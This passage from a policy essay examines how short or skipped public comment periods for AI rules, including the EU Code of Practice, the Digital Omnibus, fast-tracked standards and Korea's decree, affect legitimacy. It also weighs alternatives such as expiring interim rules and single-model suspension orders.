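A developer can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Euronews (2025) reported that the AI Office, a unit within the Commission, ran the process and appointed thirteen experts to write the text. In July 2024 the office invited people to take part and opened a general consultation, which drew more than 430 responses. Nearly 1,000 participants then joined four working groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The participants included developers, other businesses, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics.

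| Draft | Published | Comments due | Days allowed | A provision that changed in the next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 14, 2024 | November 28 | 14 | The second draft split risks into those developers must assess and those they need only consider |
| Second | December 19, 2024 | January 15, 2025 | 27 | The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional group |
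| Third | March 11, 2025 | March 30 | 19 | The final Code dropped a measure on checking datasets obtained from others |

Anyone could read the drafts, but the AI Office sent each round's feedback survey only to participants and official observers. People who missed the call for participants in summer 2024 therefore had no formal way to object to text that first appeared in March 2025.

The three windows add up to 60 days, the length that American presidents have recommended for a single draft. None reached the four weeks that the Commission normally allows for draft implementing rules, and the longest ran over Christmas and New Year. Unlike one long window, three rounds let people see how the drafters responded and object to what they added. But everyone has to read a long technical text three times, which is hard for a group with only one person working on the subject.

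The drafters were also short of time. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports 354 written submissions on the first draft, and the second draft came out 21 days after the submission deadline. In the *Opening statement by the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, the experts leading the work wrote that, given the short timeframe, they had focused mainly on clarifications, essential details and proportionality. This is better evidence of haste than most complaints, since it comes from the people who had to use the comments.

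Despite the short comment windows, the AI Office published the Code on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the Act's May 2 deadline. The drafters spent 102 days on the text after the last window closed, longer than all three windows combined. An extra week for comments in each round would have added three weeks to a process that took almost eight months from the first draft.

### Complaints about access

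*Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, is the most detailed criticism. It draws on interviews with participants and leaked lobbying papers. Participants complained of short deadlines and little notice, and some had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document under discussion. In the online meetings, they could not unmute themselves or use a chat, and the chairs normally took the ten submitted questions with the most votes. The European Writers' Council complained to the responsible commissioner about a "rushed procedure".

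Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs in each round. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees. The Commission did not answer the campaigners' questions before they published, but the AI Office had already explained that developers were the Code's "main addressees". The Act lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and other businesses may "support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the office to include civil society.

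Separate meetings are easier to defend if everyone else can read the minutes. The Commission said in December 2024 that it would share them with all participants, but according to the campaigners' sources, it did not. In March 2025, the chairs announced that they planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 described a single civil society workshop near the end of the process, at which organizers said that only minor changes were still possible.

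Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers. This was true in the plenary, where developers were a small minority of the approved organizations. But developers also had their own meetings with the drafters, and the Code would be useless without their signatures, so their numbers in the plenary are a poor measure of their influence.

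The change on discrimination is the campaigners' best evidence that access mattered. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The identical wording shows that the companies coordinated or drew on a common text, but not that the drafters acted on their request. By then the Commission was promising lighter regulation and the US government was pressing it in the same direction, so the drafters might have made the change anyway.

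The public saw no new draft between March 11 and July 10. In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access, including to the latest text. If so, those companies could comment on wording that the other participants had not seen.

According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025), campaign groups also complained about the Commission's consultants to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. The consultants had business ties to companies that develop AI models. Insiders said the consultants organized meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such business ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.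 But any summary leaves things out, and participants would have had no way of knowing whether their arguments had been dropped.

Earlier drafts had tended to weaken developers' duties, but the final Code weakened some and strengthened others. Its copyright chapter dropped the measure on outside datasets, which had begun as a duty of "due diligence" and was reduced to "reasonable efforts" in the third draft. The chapter strengthened the measure on infringing output, asking for technical safeguards to prevent it rather than the third draft's reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk. The safety chapter went from 16 commitments to 10, partly by merging them. Discrimination stayed off the list of risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess, but developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for risks beyond that list.

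Participants had no chance to comment on these last changes. In California, an agency that makes substantial changes to a draft must normally reopen comment for at least 15 days. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the Code on August 1, the day before the duties began. Most large developers signed, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

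### Guidelines and implementing rules

The Commission followed a more conventional process for its non-binding guidelines on general-purpose models. The guidelines explain which models the Act covers and who counts as a model's provider. The Commission published its preliminary approach on April 22, 2025, took comments for 30 days, and released the guidelines on July 18.

The main thresholds changed between April and July. The April document would have presumed that a model was general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^22 operations and it could generate text or images. The July version raised the threshold to 10^23 operations. The Commission also changed the test for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right. Under the April document, the modification had to use more than a third of the general threshold. Under the July version,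 it had to use more than a third of the computation that went into the original model, which is a far higher threshold for anyone adapting a large model.

Both changes eased the burden on smaller businesses, which had an obvious reason to ask for them. As with the American rules, though, officials may have reconsidered on their own rather than in response to comments. Still, the Commission sought public comment on specific numbers for a month and then changed them, which is how a consultation is supposed to work.

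In 2026 the Commission consulted on a draft implementing regulation about how it will evaluate models and impose fines. It normally allows four weeks for comments on such drafts, and a committee of member states must give its opinion before the Commission can adopt one. It is unclear how much the comments changed the text.

The draft would give the Commission several powers that outsiders might question. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the Commission could demand access to a model's source code and weights and require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what evaluators were doing. It could bring in outside experts after checking their financial and contractual ties. In urgent cases, it could keep a model off the market before finishing its investigation.

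A developer facing a fine would get at least 14 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The 14-day minimum matches the time participants had for the Code's first draft. The consultation was the natural place for small developers to object if they found 14 days too short, because the minimum will apply in every later case unless the Commission allows more time.

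### How the Commission prepared the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. By 2025 it was clear that the technical standards that companies needed would be late. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would postpone the high-risk rules until standards or other support were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The proposal would also change several other parts of the Act.

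The Commission asked for views several times before publishing its proposal, but never on a draft. In the spring of 2025 it ran three consultations on related subjects, each with questions about simplifying digital law, and received 718 responses. A call for evidence on the whole digital package then ran for 28 days, from September 16 to October 14, and received 513 responses. The Commission also collected 106 responses from small businesses through a separate panel. It published the proposal 36 days after the call closed. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes these consultations as "quite brief". Business groups used the call to ask for later deadlines, while campaigners and citizens disputed the need for them.

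The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares policy options and their effects. In its explanatory text, reproduced in *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), a file from Estonia's Government Office (Riigikantselei), the Commission described the amendments as technical and found no options worth comparing. Under its procedural rules, a proposal that needs an impact assessment also needs a full public consultation, normally of 12 weeks, so calling the amendments technical allowed the Commission to avoid both the assessment and the consultation.

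Parts of the proposal were hard to describe that way. One amendment removed companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI and instead required governments to promote such knowledge. The Commission expected this to save businesses €222.75 million a year, about half of its total estimated savings. Whether employers or governments should be responsible for training is a policy choice, and so is the form of the delay. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, wanted fixed dates instead of dates that depended on the standards, and an impact assessment could have compared the two.

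Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird told Euronews (2025) that the process "bypasses the usual impact assessments and consultations". The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, argued that an impact assessment and a consultation should have come before the proposal. The criticism is right about the assessment but too sweeping about consultation, since the Commission did hold a four-week call. However, people had no text, or even a list of specific amendments, to respond to.

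Unlike an American agency's final rule, an EU proposal still has to go through elected legislators, who can rewrite it. The Commission collected feedback on the wider package until March 13, 2026, according to the *Consultation submission* by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain. Member state governments adopted their negotiating position on the AI part that same day, so the last comments came too late to shape that position.

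Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, as IAPP's *AI Act Omnibus* (2026) notes. The law took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the rules it postponed would have applied, so the deadline was a real constraint. A 12-week consultation that began in September would have pushed the proposal into the new year and might have delayed the law past the deadline. But the Commission could have started earlier, since the August 2026 date had been in the Act since 2024.

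The final law also contains new bans, including one on AI-generated intimate content (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). None of the main changes the Commission proposed was a new ban. People who answered the call for evidence in October could not have known that one was coming, and could object only by approaching the legislators.

### The Ombudsman's findings on urgent proposals

On November 25, 2025, six days after the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared other proposals that it called urgent. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) concerns four proposals raised in three complaints and does not cover the AI amendments.

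| Proposal | Date presented | Shortcomings she identified |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment of the directive on companies' duty to check for harm in their supply chains, part of a package called Omnibus I | February 26, 2025 | Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to review it; unbalanced consultation |
| Regulation on police cooperation against migrant smuggling | November 28, 2023 | No explanation of how urgency limited the options; supporting evidence published late |
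| Directive on the crime of helping people enter or stay without authorization | November 28, 2023 | No reason given for omitting an impact assessment; supporting evidence published late |
| Amendment of farm subsidy rules after protests by farmers | March 15, 2024 | Consulted only four farming organizations; published its evidence seven months after the law passed |

The Commission's procedural rules allow exceptions for "political urgency" but do not define it. The Commission argued that the rules are not binding law and that it needs freedom to react to events. Anjinho accepted that it must sometimes act fast, but held that a body that publishes rules for itself creates an expectation that it will follow them, and must give reasons when it does not. She also distinguished urgency from priority. The Commission had defended the supply chain proposal as urgent for competitiveness, while it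 described simplification on its website as a priority. She wrote that the Commission's reading of the term would let its leaders call almost any situation urgent.

Like the proposals in these cases, the Digital Omnibus lacked an impact assessment, but the finding does not transfer directly. Nobody disputed that the proposals in the Ombudsman's cases would normally have needed an assessment, but this is disputed for the AI amendments because the Commission relied on their technical nature instead of urgency. The Commission also held a public call for evidence, which it had not done for the farm or supply chain amendments. A complaint about the Digital Omnibus would first have to show that the Commission had real policy options to compare, and the amendment on staff training would be a good first example.

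The Commission answered the recommendation in February 2026, and in April it listed what it would consider when deciding whether a matter is urgent: shocks or crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The last criterion is nearly circular, but the one on legal deadlines would clearly have covered the Digital Omnibus. The Commission also promised to record and publish its reasons for exceptions, and named a call for evidence as the main way to consult on urgent proposals. The Digital Omnibus had one, so its preparation may become the model for future urgent laws.

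European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the cases on June 23, 2026. Her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) welcomes the Commission's reply but finds it unclear what the Commission will do. The Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot order them. Anjinho said she would look at the issue again once the Commission had revised its rules.

### Faster standards

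CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies, write the European standards whose delay led to the Digital Omnibus. These standards cover high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. If the Commission accepts a standard as "harmonised", companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. A harmonised standard therefore matters much more than an ordinary voluntary one, even though no legislature votes on it.

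On October 14–16, 2025, the two bodies' technical boards adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Ordinarily, a working group of a joint committee, JTC 21, drafts a standard and settles members' comments on it. The draft then goes to a public enquiry through the national standards bodies, the committee revises it, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.

The decision shortened the procedure both before and after the public enquiry. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments", according to CEN and CENELEC. If the public enquiry favored a draft, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote and address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation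 Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, adds that a new calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments.

The public enquiry therefore still takes place, but comments may come too late to affect the standard that companies use first. If a consumer group found a flaw in an accuracy test and the committee agreed, companies could still rely on the flawed test until a new version appeared. The American procedure that INCITS follows is stricter on this point because it requires the committee to try to resolve objections before publishing the standard.

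The small group may also be unrepresentative. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), published before the decision, found that civil society organizations made up only 9 percent of JTC 21's members. A group chosen from the most active experts will probably lean further toward organizations that can pay someone to attend regularly. CEN and CENELEC responded to such concerns by saying that they had consulted the organizations representing consumers, workers and small businesses, that the enquiry remained open to everyone, and that the measures were temporary.

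The case for speed depends partly on why the standards were late. Commission officials supported the decision and told the committee in November 2025 that the main cause of the delay was a shortage of technical expertise. If they were right, it makes sense to concentrate the few available experts on six drafts. But disagreement also took time, and the working group on risk management was still reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. A smaller group can finish sooner by leaving such disputes unsettled.

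Roberts and Ziosi suggest a different remedy in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* They interviewed 50 standards experts, using fairness in large language models as a case study, and concluded that formal standards bodies are too slow for the newest technical questions. They suggest that these bodies write general standards on settled matters and leave detailed tests to faster partner institutions. This would preserve the slower procedure where agreement is possible, but the partners would need their own consultation rules.

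The reason for skipping the vote has since become weaker. When the boards met, companies faced an August 2026 deadline. The Digital Omnibus has now moved the earliest high-risk deadline to December 2027, about a year after the target date for the standards. Companies need time to put a standard into practice, but they could spare the eight weeks a formal vote normally takes more easily than under the old deadline.

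### South Korea's decree

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act a year before it took effect on January 22, 2026. The act left important details, including the threshold of 10^26 operations for safety duties, to a government decree. The science ministry released an early version of the decree in September 2025 and opened the formal notice period on November 12. The period ran until December 22, the 40 days Korean law normally requires.

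The comment window was longer than any single window for the EU Code, and anyone could respond to an actual legal text. But it left the government only 31 days to consider the comments, complete its internal reviews and adopt the decree before the Act began to apply. Companies had even less time to study the final wording. The ministry kept the statutory date and the full comment window, but promised not to impose fines for at least a year to give companies more time.

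## How shortened consultation affects legitimacy

A rule is legitimate in the normative sense if the people it affects ought to accept it, even if they dislike it, and in the sociological sense if they do accept it. A rule adopted in one sitting without consultation could meet no protest because few people noticed it, while a rule that took a year of consultation might meet strong protest. Surveys and experiments measure whether people accept a rule, but they can't show whether people ought to.

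Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, connects the two senses of legitimacy. He starts from the premise that beliefs about legitimacy make people feel obliged to obey a policy that hurts their interests, even when they could easily get away with disobeying. A policy therefore needs a stronger justification the more it interferes with things people care about. A rule on how much risk of a catastrophe is tolerable needs far more justification than a rule on the format of a report, which needs little.

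### Participation, process and results

In 1965 the political scientist David Easton described politics as a system that takes in citizens' demands and support and produces decisions. Scharpf used this model to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, in which decisions respond to what citizens want. Output legitimacy comes from government for the people, in which decisions solve their problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is efficient, transparent and open to consultation, and whether someone is accountable for the result.

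A comment window can contribute to input, throughput and output legitimacy, since it lets people take part, exposes the process to criticism and may catch mistakes. Schmidt counts consultation with organized groups mainly as throughput, but acknowledges that the line between throughput and input is blurry. Shortening the window damages some kinds of legitimacy more than others. A ten-day window weakens participation more than process if the agency answers every objection in print. Ignoring the comments does more harm to the process, even if the window lasts 90 days.

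Same-session adoption gives up most of the legitimacy that comes from public participation and a good process, and relies on good results. Scharpf doubts that good results can be enough in a democracy, because strength in one respect does not fully make up for failure in another. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, similarly argues that legitimacy requires a good process, but that a good process cannot replace participation or results.

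### Why unelected officials owe people a hearing

Statutes leave agencies to decide questions of value as well as technical details, so the legislature's vote may not give their rules all the democratic authority they need. Mendelson (2011), in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, gives the example of drug approval, where officials decide both whether a drug is safe and how safe it has to be. An AI regulator would similarly have to decide how large a chance of serious misuse to tolerate in a useful model. Mendelson quotes Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 2001 that agency officials have "neither democratic warrant nor special competence" to make such value judgments.

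Legal scholars give two explanations of how consultation could supply some of the missing authority. The pluralist view, which Mendelson draws from Richard Stewart, is that an agency acts a little like a legislature by hearing many affected interests and balancing them. Mark Seidenfeld's civic republican view is that officials deliberate on the public's behalf and must give reasons for their decisions.

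A short comment period is a bigger problem for legitimacy on the pluralist view than on the civic republican view, because it leaves some interests out. Civic republicans care more about the quality of the agency's reasoning than the number of days, and they already concede that an ordinary comment period is too short for commenters to persuade one another.

Both views require the hearing to come before the decision. Herz, in *E-Rulemaking's Democratic Transformation*, quotes the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who valued notice and comment partly because people could speak while the agency's positions were "still fluid". This requirement is a stronger objection to same-session adoption than to a short consultation period, which gives people a poor hearing rather than none.

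### Whether the hearing is theatre

Elliott (1992) compared notice and comment to Japanese Kabuki theatre in *Re-Inventing Rulemaking*. In this view, the comment period is a stylized performance, and the real exchange between officials and outsiders happens elsewhere, mostly earlier. If so, shortening the comment period does little harm.

*Participation in the U.S. Administrative Process* explains one reason agencies contact outside groups early. US law puts almost no restrictions on how an agency prepares its draft, so the agency can lower the risk of a lawsuit by negotiating the text in advance with the groups most likely to sue. Public comments can also fail to change a plan. Mendelson describes a 2003 proceeding in which the Federal Communications Commission received over a million comments on a plan to let companies own more media outlets, and kept to the plan even though 99.9 percent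 of the comments opposed it. An agency should not treat comments as votes, but Mendelson argues that officials wrongly discount comments about values, the questions on which officials have the least authority of their own.

The objection that consultation is theatre is a weak argument for shorter comment periods. If the real bargaining happens in private, the comment period is the only part of the process open to people who were not invited to the private talks, and removing it would not change those talks. There is also evidence that agencies sometimes copy commenters' words into final rules, which suggests that the decision is not always made before comments arrive.

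The objection is stronger against officials who defend a rule by pointing out that everyone had a chance to comment. Mendelson thinks agencies should either take comments on values more seriously or admit that participation has a limited function. By that standard, three weeks of comment on two open questions would be more honest than 90 days on a text that officials do not intend to change.

### Whether commenters speak for the public

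The people who comment on rules are not representative of the public, and businesses dominate many dockets. Mendelson attributes this partly to the free-rider problem. A company facing large compliance costs has good reason to pay for a detailed comment, but when a benefit is spread over millions of people, each of them can leave the work to somebody else. Frontier AI is an extreme case because the costs fall on a handful of developers while the benefits are spread over nearly everyone.

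A survey is a much better way to find out what the public wants than a comment docket. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents generally preferred AI rules that put safety ahead of innovation, but this preference was weaker among those with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs. If people who write comments tend to come from this group, which seems likely, even a docket full of comments from individuals could understate public concern about safety.

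But measuring opinion is only one purpose of consultation. A court hears both parties because its ruling will bind them, not because they represent the public. For the same reason, a developer that could lose the right to release a model should have a chance to object, however unusual its views. The bias among commenters is therefore a poor reason to shorten the consultation period, especially since the groups that already struggle to take part would probably drop out first.

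### Whether election or expertise is enough

Elected politicians can authorize an agency, control it and reverse its rules. In the United States, the president's control grew on June 29, 2026, when *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of some expert agencies from dismissal. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, this makes it easier for the public to know who is responsible for an agency's actions.

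Mendelson's doubts about presidential control still apply. Presidential elections are infrequent and offer very few candidates, each with positions on many subjects. Voters often have no settled view on a regulatory question. Presidents also influence rules out of public view. More than 90 percent of the significant rules that the White House reviewed under President Obama changed during review, and the public could learn very little about how. Winning an election gives a president authority to govern, but it reveals almost nothing about how voters would want a regulator to test an AI model. The argument that election confers legitimacy is stronger for a number that legislators themselves vote into a statute.

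Scharpf argues that regulation nearly always creates losers. A release standard could delay a product, favor large developers over small ones, and leave the public exposed to whatever risk the regulator considers acceptable. Scharpf is answering the argument from expertise, which holds that good regulation makes people better off and politics would only spoil it. He attributes a version of this argument to Giandomenico Majone, who saw the EU mainly as a regulator that promotes efficiency and so needs little democratic input.

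Expert decisions are also hard for outsiders to check, but more procedure can make this worse. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes a recent revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air. The agency took three years to change one number, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation. Few citizens could follow that, and a government that seems slow and incomprehensible may lose legitimacy too. This is the best argument against simply adding more consultation, although the comment window was only a small part of the three years.

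### Experiments on procedure and acceptance

Since the 1970s, researchers including the psychologists John Thibaut and Tom Tyler and the law professor Laurens Walker have argued that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they consider the procedure fair. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley varied when students could give their views on a work goal. Students who spoke before the experimenter set the goal rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still rated it fairer than students who could not give their views at all.

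The students responded partly to a hearing that could not affect the outcome, which suggests that inviting comments on a rule already in force may recover some of the lost goodwill. For the same reason, acceptance is a poor test of whether a procedure is fair.

The experiment closest to rulemaking is by Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision-making*. They gave 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 leaders of food, packaging, retail and hospitality companies each one of five newspaper articles about a fictitious European rule requiring organic packaging for all food, at some cost to companies and shoppers. The articles differed only in whom the regulator had consulted. Readers then rated the regulator's procedure and its decision separately. The table gives the procedure ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

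| Consultation described in the article | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Public consultation open to anyone | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Committee of business and citizen groups | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Citizens viewed a business-only committee no more favorably than no consultation. They preferred a balanced committee to an open consultation, perhaps because the article told them that both sides had taken part. The groups of company leaders had just 40 to 49 people each, so only the open consultation and the balanced committee scored clearly higher than no consultation.

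Consultation did not make people more willing to accept the rule itself. Average acceptance was 0.71 among citizens and 0.61 among company leaders, with no clear differences between the five articles.

Beyers and Arras nevertheless suggest that consultation may help indirectly, because people who approved of the procedure were also more likely to accept the rule, especially if they were on the political right. Their figures cast doubt on this. Among citizens, acceptance of the rule was 0.51 higher at the top of the procedure scale than at the bottom. If approval of the procedure had caused that difference, the balanced committee, which raised ratings of the procedure by 0.17, should have raised acceptance by about 0.09. The measured change was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.04. More probably, many people who liked the rule also thought well of how the regulator made it, a possibility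 that Beyers and Arras acknowledge.

The experiment has other limits. Belgians are used to negotiated policy and mostly favored the rule, and only 4.4 percent of the companies approached took part. In a pilot study, people who read only about the outcome said they couldn't judge the procedure, so the researchers had to tell one group explicitly that no organizations had been involved. In real life, many people would never hear how a regulator had consulted.

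Earlier studies that Beyers and Arras review had broadly similar findings. In experiments on climate policy in India, the United States and China, people viewed a procedure more favorably when it included both business and civil society. Other experiments compared decisions by politicians, experts and referendums, and found that people's views of the outcome mattered whatever the procedure. Revealing how officials reached a decision often had no effect on acceptance and sometimes reduced it, while explaining the reasons for a policy worked better.

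In the main recent experiment on AI rules, Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of hypothetical proposals that varied in whether they emphasized safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms made the rules, and whether the approach was national or international. Emphasizing safety rather than innovation shifted support by 12 percentage points, about four times as much as either of the other features. People seem to care more about what an AI rule is for than about who makes it, but the experiment did not test consultation, and this pattern need not hold for every aspect of procedure.

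People's answers about who should regulate AI are also not very stable. *Lost in Translation* cites a 2024 poll in which people preferred that AI companies regulate the technology, yet only 21 percent trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

These experiments compare consultation with no consultation, or one format with another. None varied the length of the comment window, and no published experiment seems to have done so. ACES's *Do governance reforms affect public acceptance* (2022) describes a design that researchers could adapt to test length. Jonathan Zeitlin and colleagues first measured which procedures people in six EU countries supported for pesticide rules, so they could study whether a favored procedure makes an unwelcome decision easier to accept. A version for AI could keep the release standard the same and vary the comment window (none, 14 days or 60 days) and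 whether there is an emergency.

### What this means for frontier AI

Because so few companies develop frontier models, officials can easily consult all of them in private. The Belgian results suggest that citizens who learn of these meetings may regard them as no consultation at all. The US briefings on the unpublished review framework resemble the business-only committee in this respect, but applying a result about food packaging in Belgium to American AI policy is a large extrapolation.

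A release standard binds a small number of companies rather than ordinary citizens, so public acceptance does little for compliance. It matters more for whether the rule survives the next election. A rushed procedure gives opponents an argument for repeal, but a comment period doesn't guarantee that a rule will last, as the fate of the 2024 reporting proposal showed.

By Scharpf's reasoning about what is at stake, the normative case for a hearing is stronger because everyone bears the risks. But an extra month of consultation would probably bring in more universities, small companies and advocacy groups, while most of the public would remain unaware of the draft. Shortening the window may therefore anger the organizations that tried to respond without reducing general support for the regulator by much. This is inference, since no study has measured either reaction.

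A longer consultation period achieves less when the case for a standard depends on unpublished tests, because outsiders will have trouble challenging it whether they have 60 days or 90. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* distinguishes between understanding a decision and knowing who is responsible for it, and secrecy need not prevent people from knowing who is responsible. An agency could also explain how much risk it was willing to accept without revealing how a model had failed a test. The transparency experiments give some reason to think such an explanation would help, though they did not involve secret evidence about AI.

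Real urgency can justify acting before consulting anyone. If a model already in use could disable hospital systems, a regulator that waited 60 days might fail the people it is meant to protect. Scharpf warns that safeguards against abuse of power also tend to reduce a government's ability to act. But urgency justifies skipping consultation only for measures that cannot wait, and officials have to show that the danger is real. The European Ombudsman found that a political priority is not the same as an emergency. It is unknown whether people forgive a short or missing consultation more readily when officials explain why they had to hurry.

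## Procedures that combine speed with consultation

A regulator that cannot wait 60 days for comments can still consult people before it drafts a rule, after it adopts one, or on a schedule known in advance. It can also deal with one dangerous model first and take longer over the general rule. These designs move consultation to another point in the process, so they depend on the regulator carrying it out.

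### Rules that expire unless readopted

An agency can adopt a rule immediately, open a comment period the same day, and set a date on which the rule ends unless the agency has considered the comments and adopted a lasting version. If the rule lasted 180 days, the limit for a California emergency rule, the agency could take comments for 60 days and use the remaining 120 to answer them and finish the new text. An end date would prevent a federal agency from keeping an interim rule in force while ignoring the comments on it, as it can now.

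Repeated renewals can defeat the purpose, as they have in New York. A legislature could allow one short extension, and only after the agency has published its replies to the comments. A release standard could also lapse while the danger remains, because the agency is short of staff or a new administration loses interest. A developer that knew the expiry date might delay releasing a model until the day after, and others might spend little on complying with a rule that could expire in six months.

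An end date matters less if agencies often revise rules without one. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2016) traced 183 rules from the EPA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Federal Communications Commission, and found 462 later revisions. The agencies had revised most of the rules at least once, and often began before a rule took effect. This is some evidence that a hasty rule need not stay as it is, although the sample covered rules in general and some of the revisions came decades later.

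Pressure from affected groups prompted many of these changes, and Wagner and colleagues warn that such revisions can favor well-organized groups over the wider public. An end date makes the agency reconsider the whole rule, including the parts that no organized group has complained about.

### Consultation before drafting

Consulting before a rule is drafted can add almost no time, because staff can read comments while they draft. It also lets officials hear people's views before committing themselves to a text. But commenters cannot identify faulty definitions until the draft is written, and officials may consult only people they already know.

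Publishing a rough draft early avoids much of this. The FRONTIER Act began as a 269-page discussion draft. One change before its introduction shortened the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI models and supports the bill, praised the sponsors for inviting scrutiny and using suggestions from across the field.

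An agency could also take comments on a working draft and then hold a shorter formal comment period on the proposal. The earlier round would help it defend the shorter period in court. The Sixth Circuit upheld the SEC's 31-day comment period partly because both sides had already assembled their arguments. A short period works less well for people who missed the first round, and for everyone if the proposal differs a lot from the working draft.

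### A fixed statute with standards updated on a cycle

A legislature can set the main duties in a statute and leave the technical details to an annex, or a set of standards, that a regulator updates on a regular schedule. People then know when they can next comment and can prepare evidence in advance. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, comes close to this design.

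| Element | Where it is set | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Five areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and loss of control | Statute | The regulator may add areas but not remove these |
| Minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks | Regulator's standards | Updated each cycle; safety margins may not fall |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Blueprint's starting definition | The regulator reviews it on a fixed cycle |
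| The whole system | Statute | Ends after nine years unless Congress renews it |

The regulator would draw on developers' published commitments, government analysis, independent research and its own examiners' findings. ARI does not specify the length of the cycle or describe a public comment step. Section 553 would normally require public comment if the regulator wrote the standards as regulations. A 60-day comment window and two full White House reviews would take 240 days, leaving about four months of an annual cycle for everything else. A six-month cycle would be impossible without shorter reviews.

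The rule against lowering safety margins also limits what comments can achieve. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if the public stayed equally safe, so a company could still get a useless test removed, but it could not get the margin itself lowered in the next cycle, even by showing that it was needlessly high. An overly cautious margin would therefore be hard to correct, which is a good reason to allow a full comment window for the first set of standards, even if later updates get a shorter one.

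ARI accepts that AI systems doing AI research could speed up development until the cycle can't keep pace. It would require developers to report on this automation every quarter, and within four business days of a major change. The reports would be confidential apart from summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. They would help the regulator notice outdated standards but give outsiders little to use in their comments.

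### Orders against a single model

A general rule rushed through in response to one model's capabilities binds every developer. An order against that model is narrower, and the regulator can issue it without deciding how to treat other models.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The incident would have to involve help with certain weapons, serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

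According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

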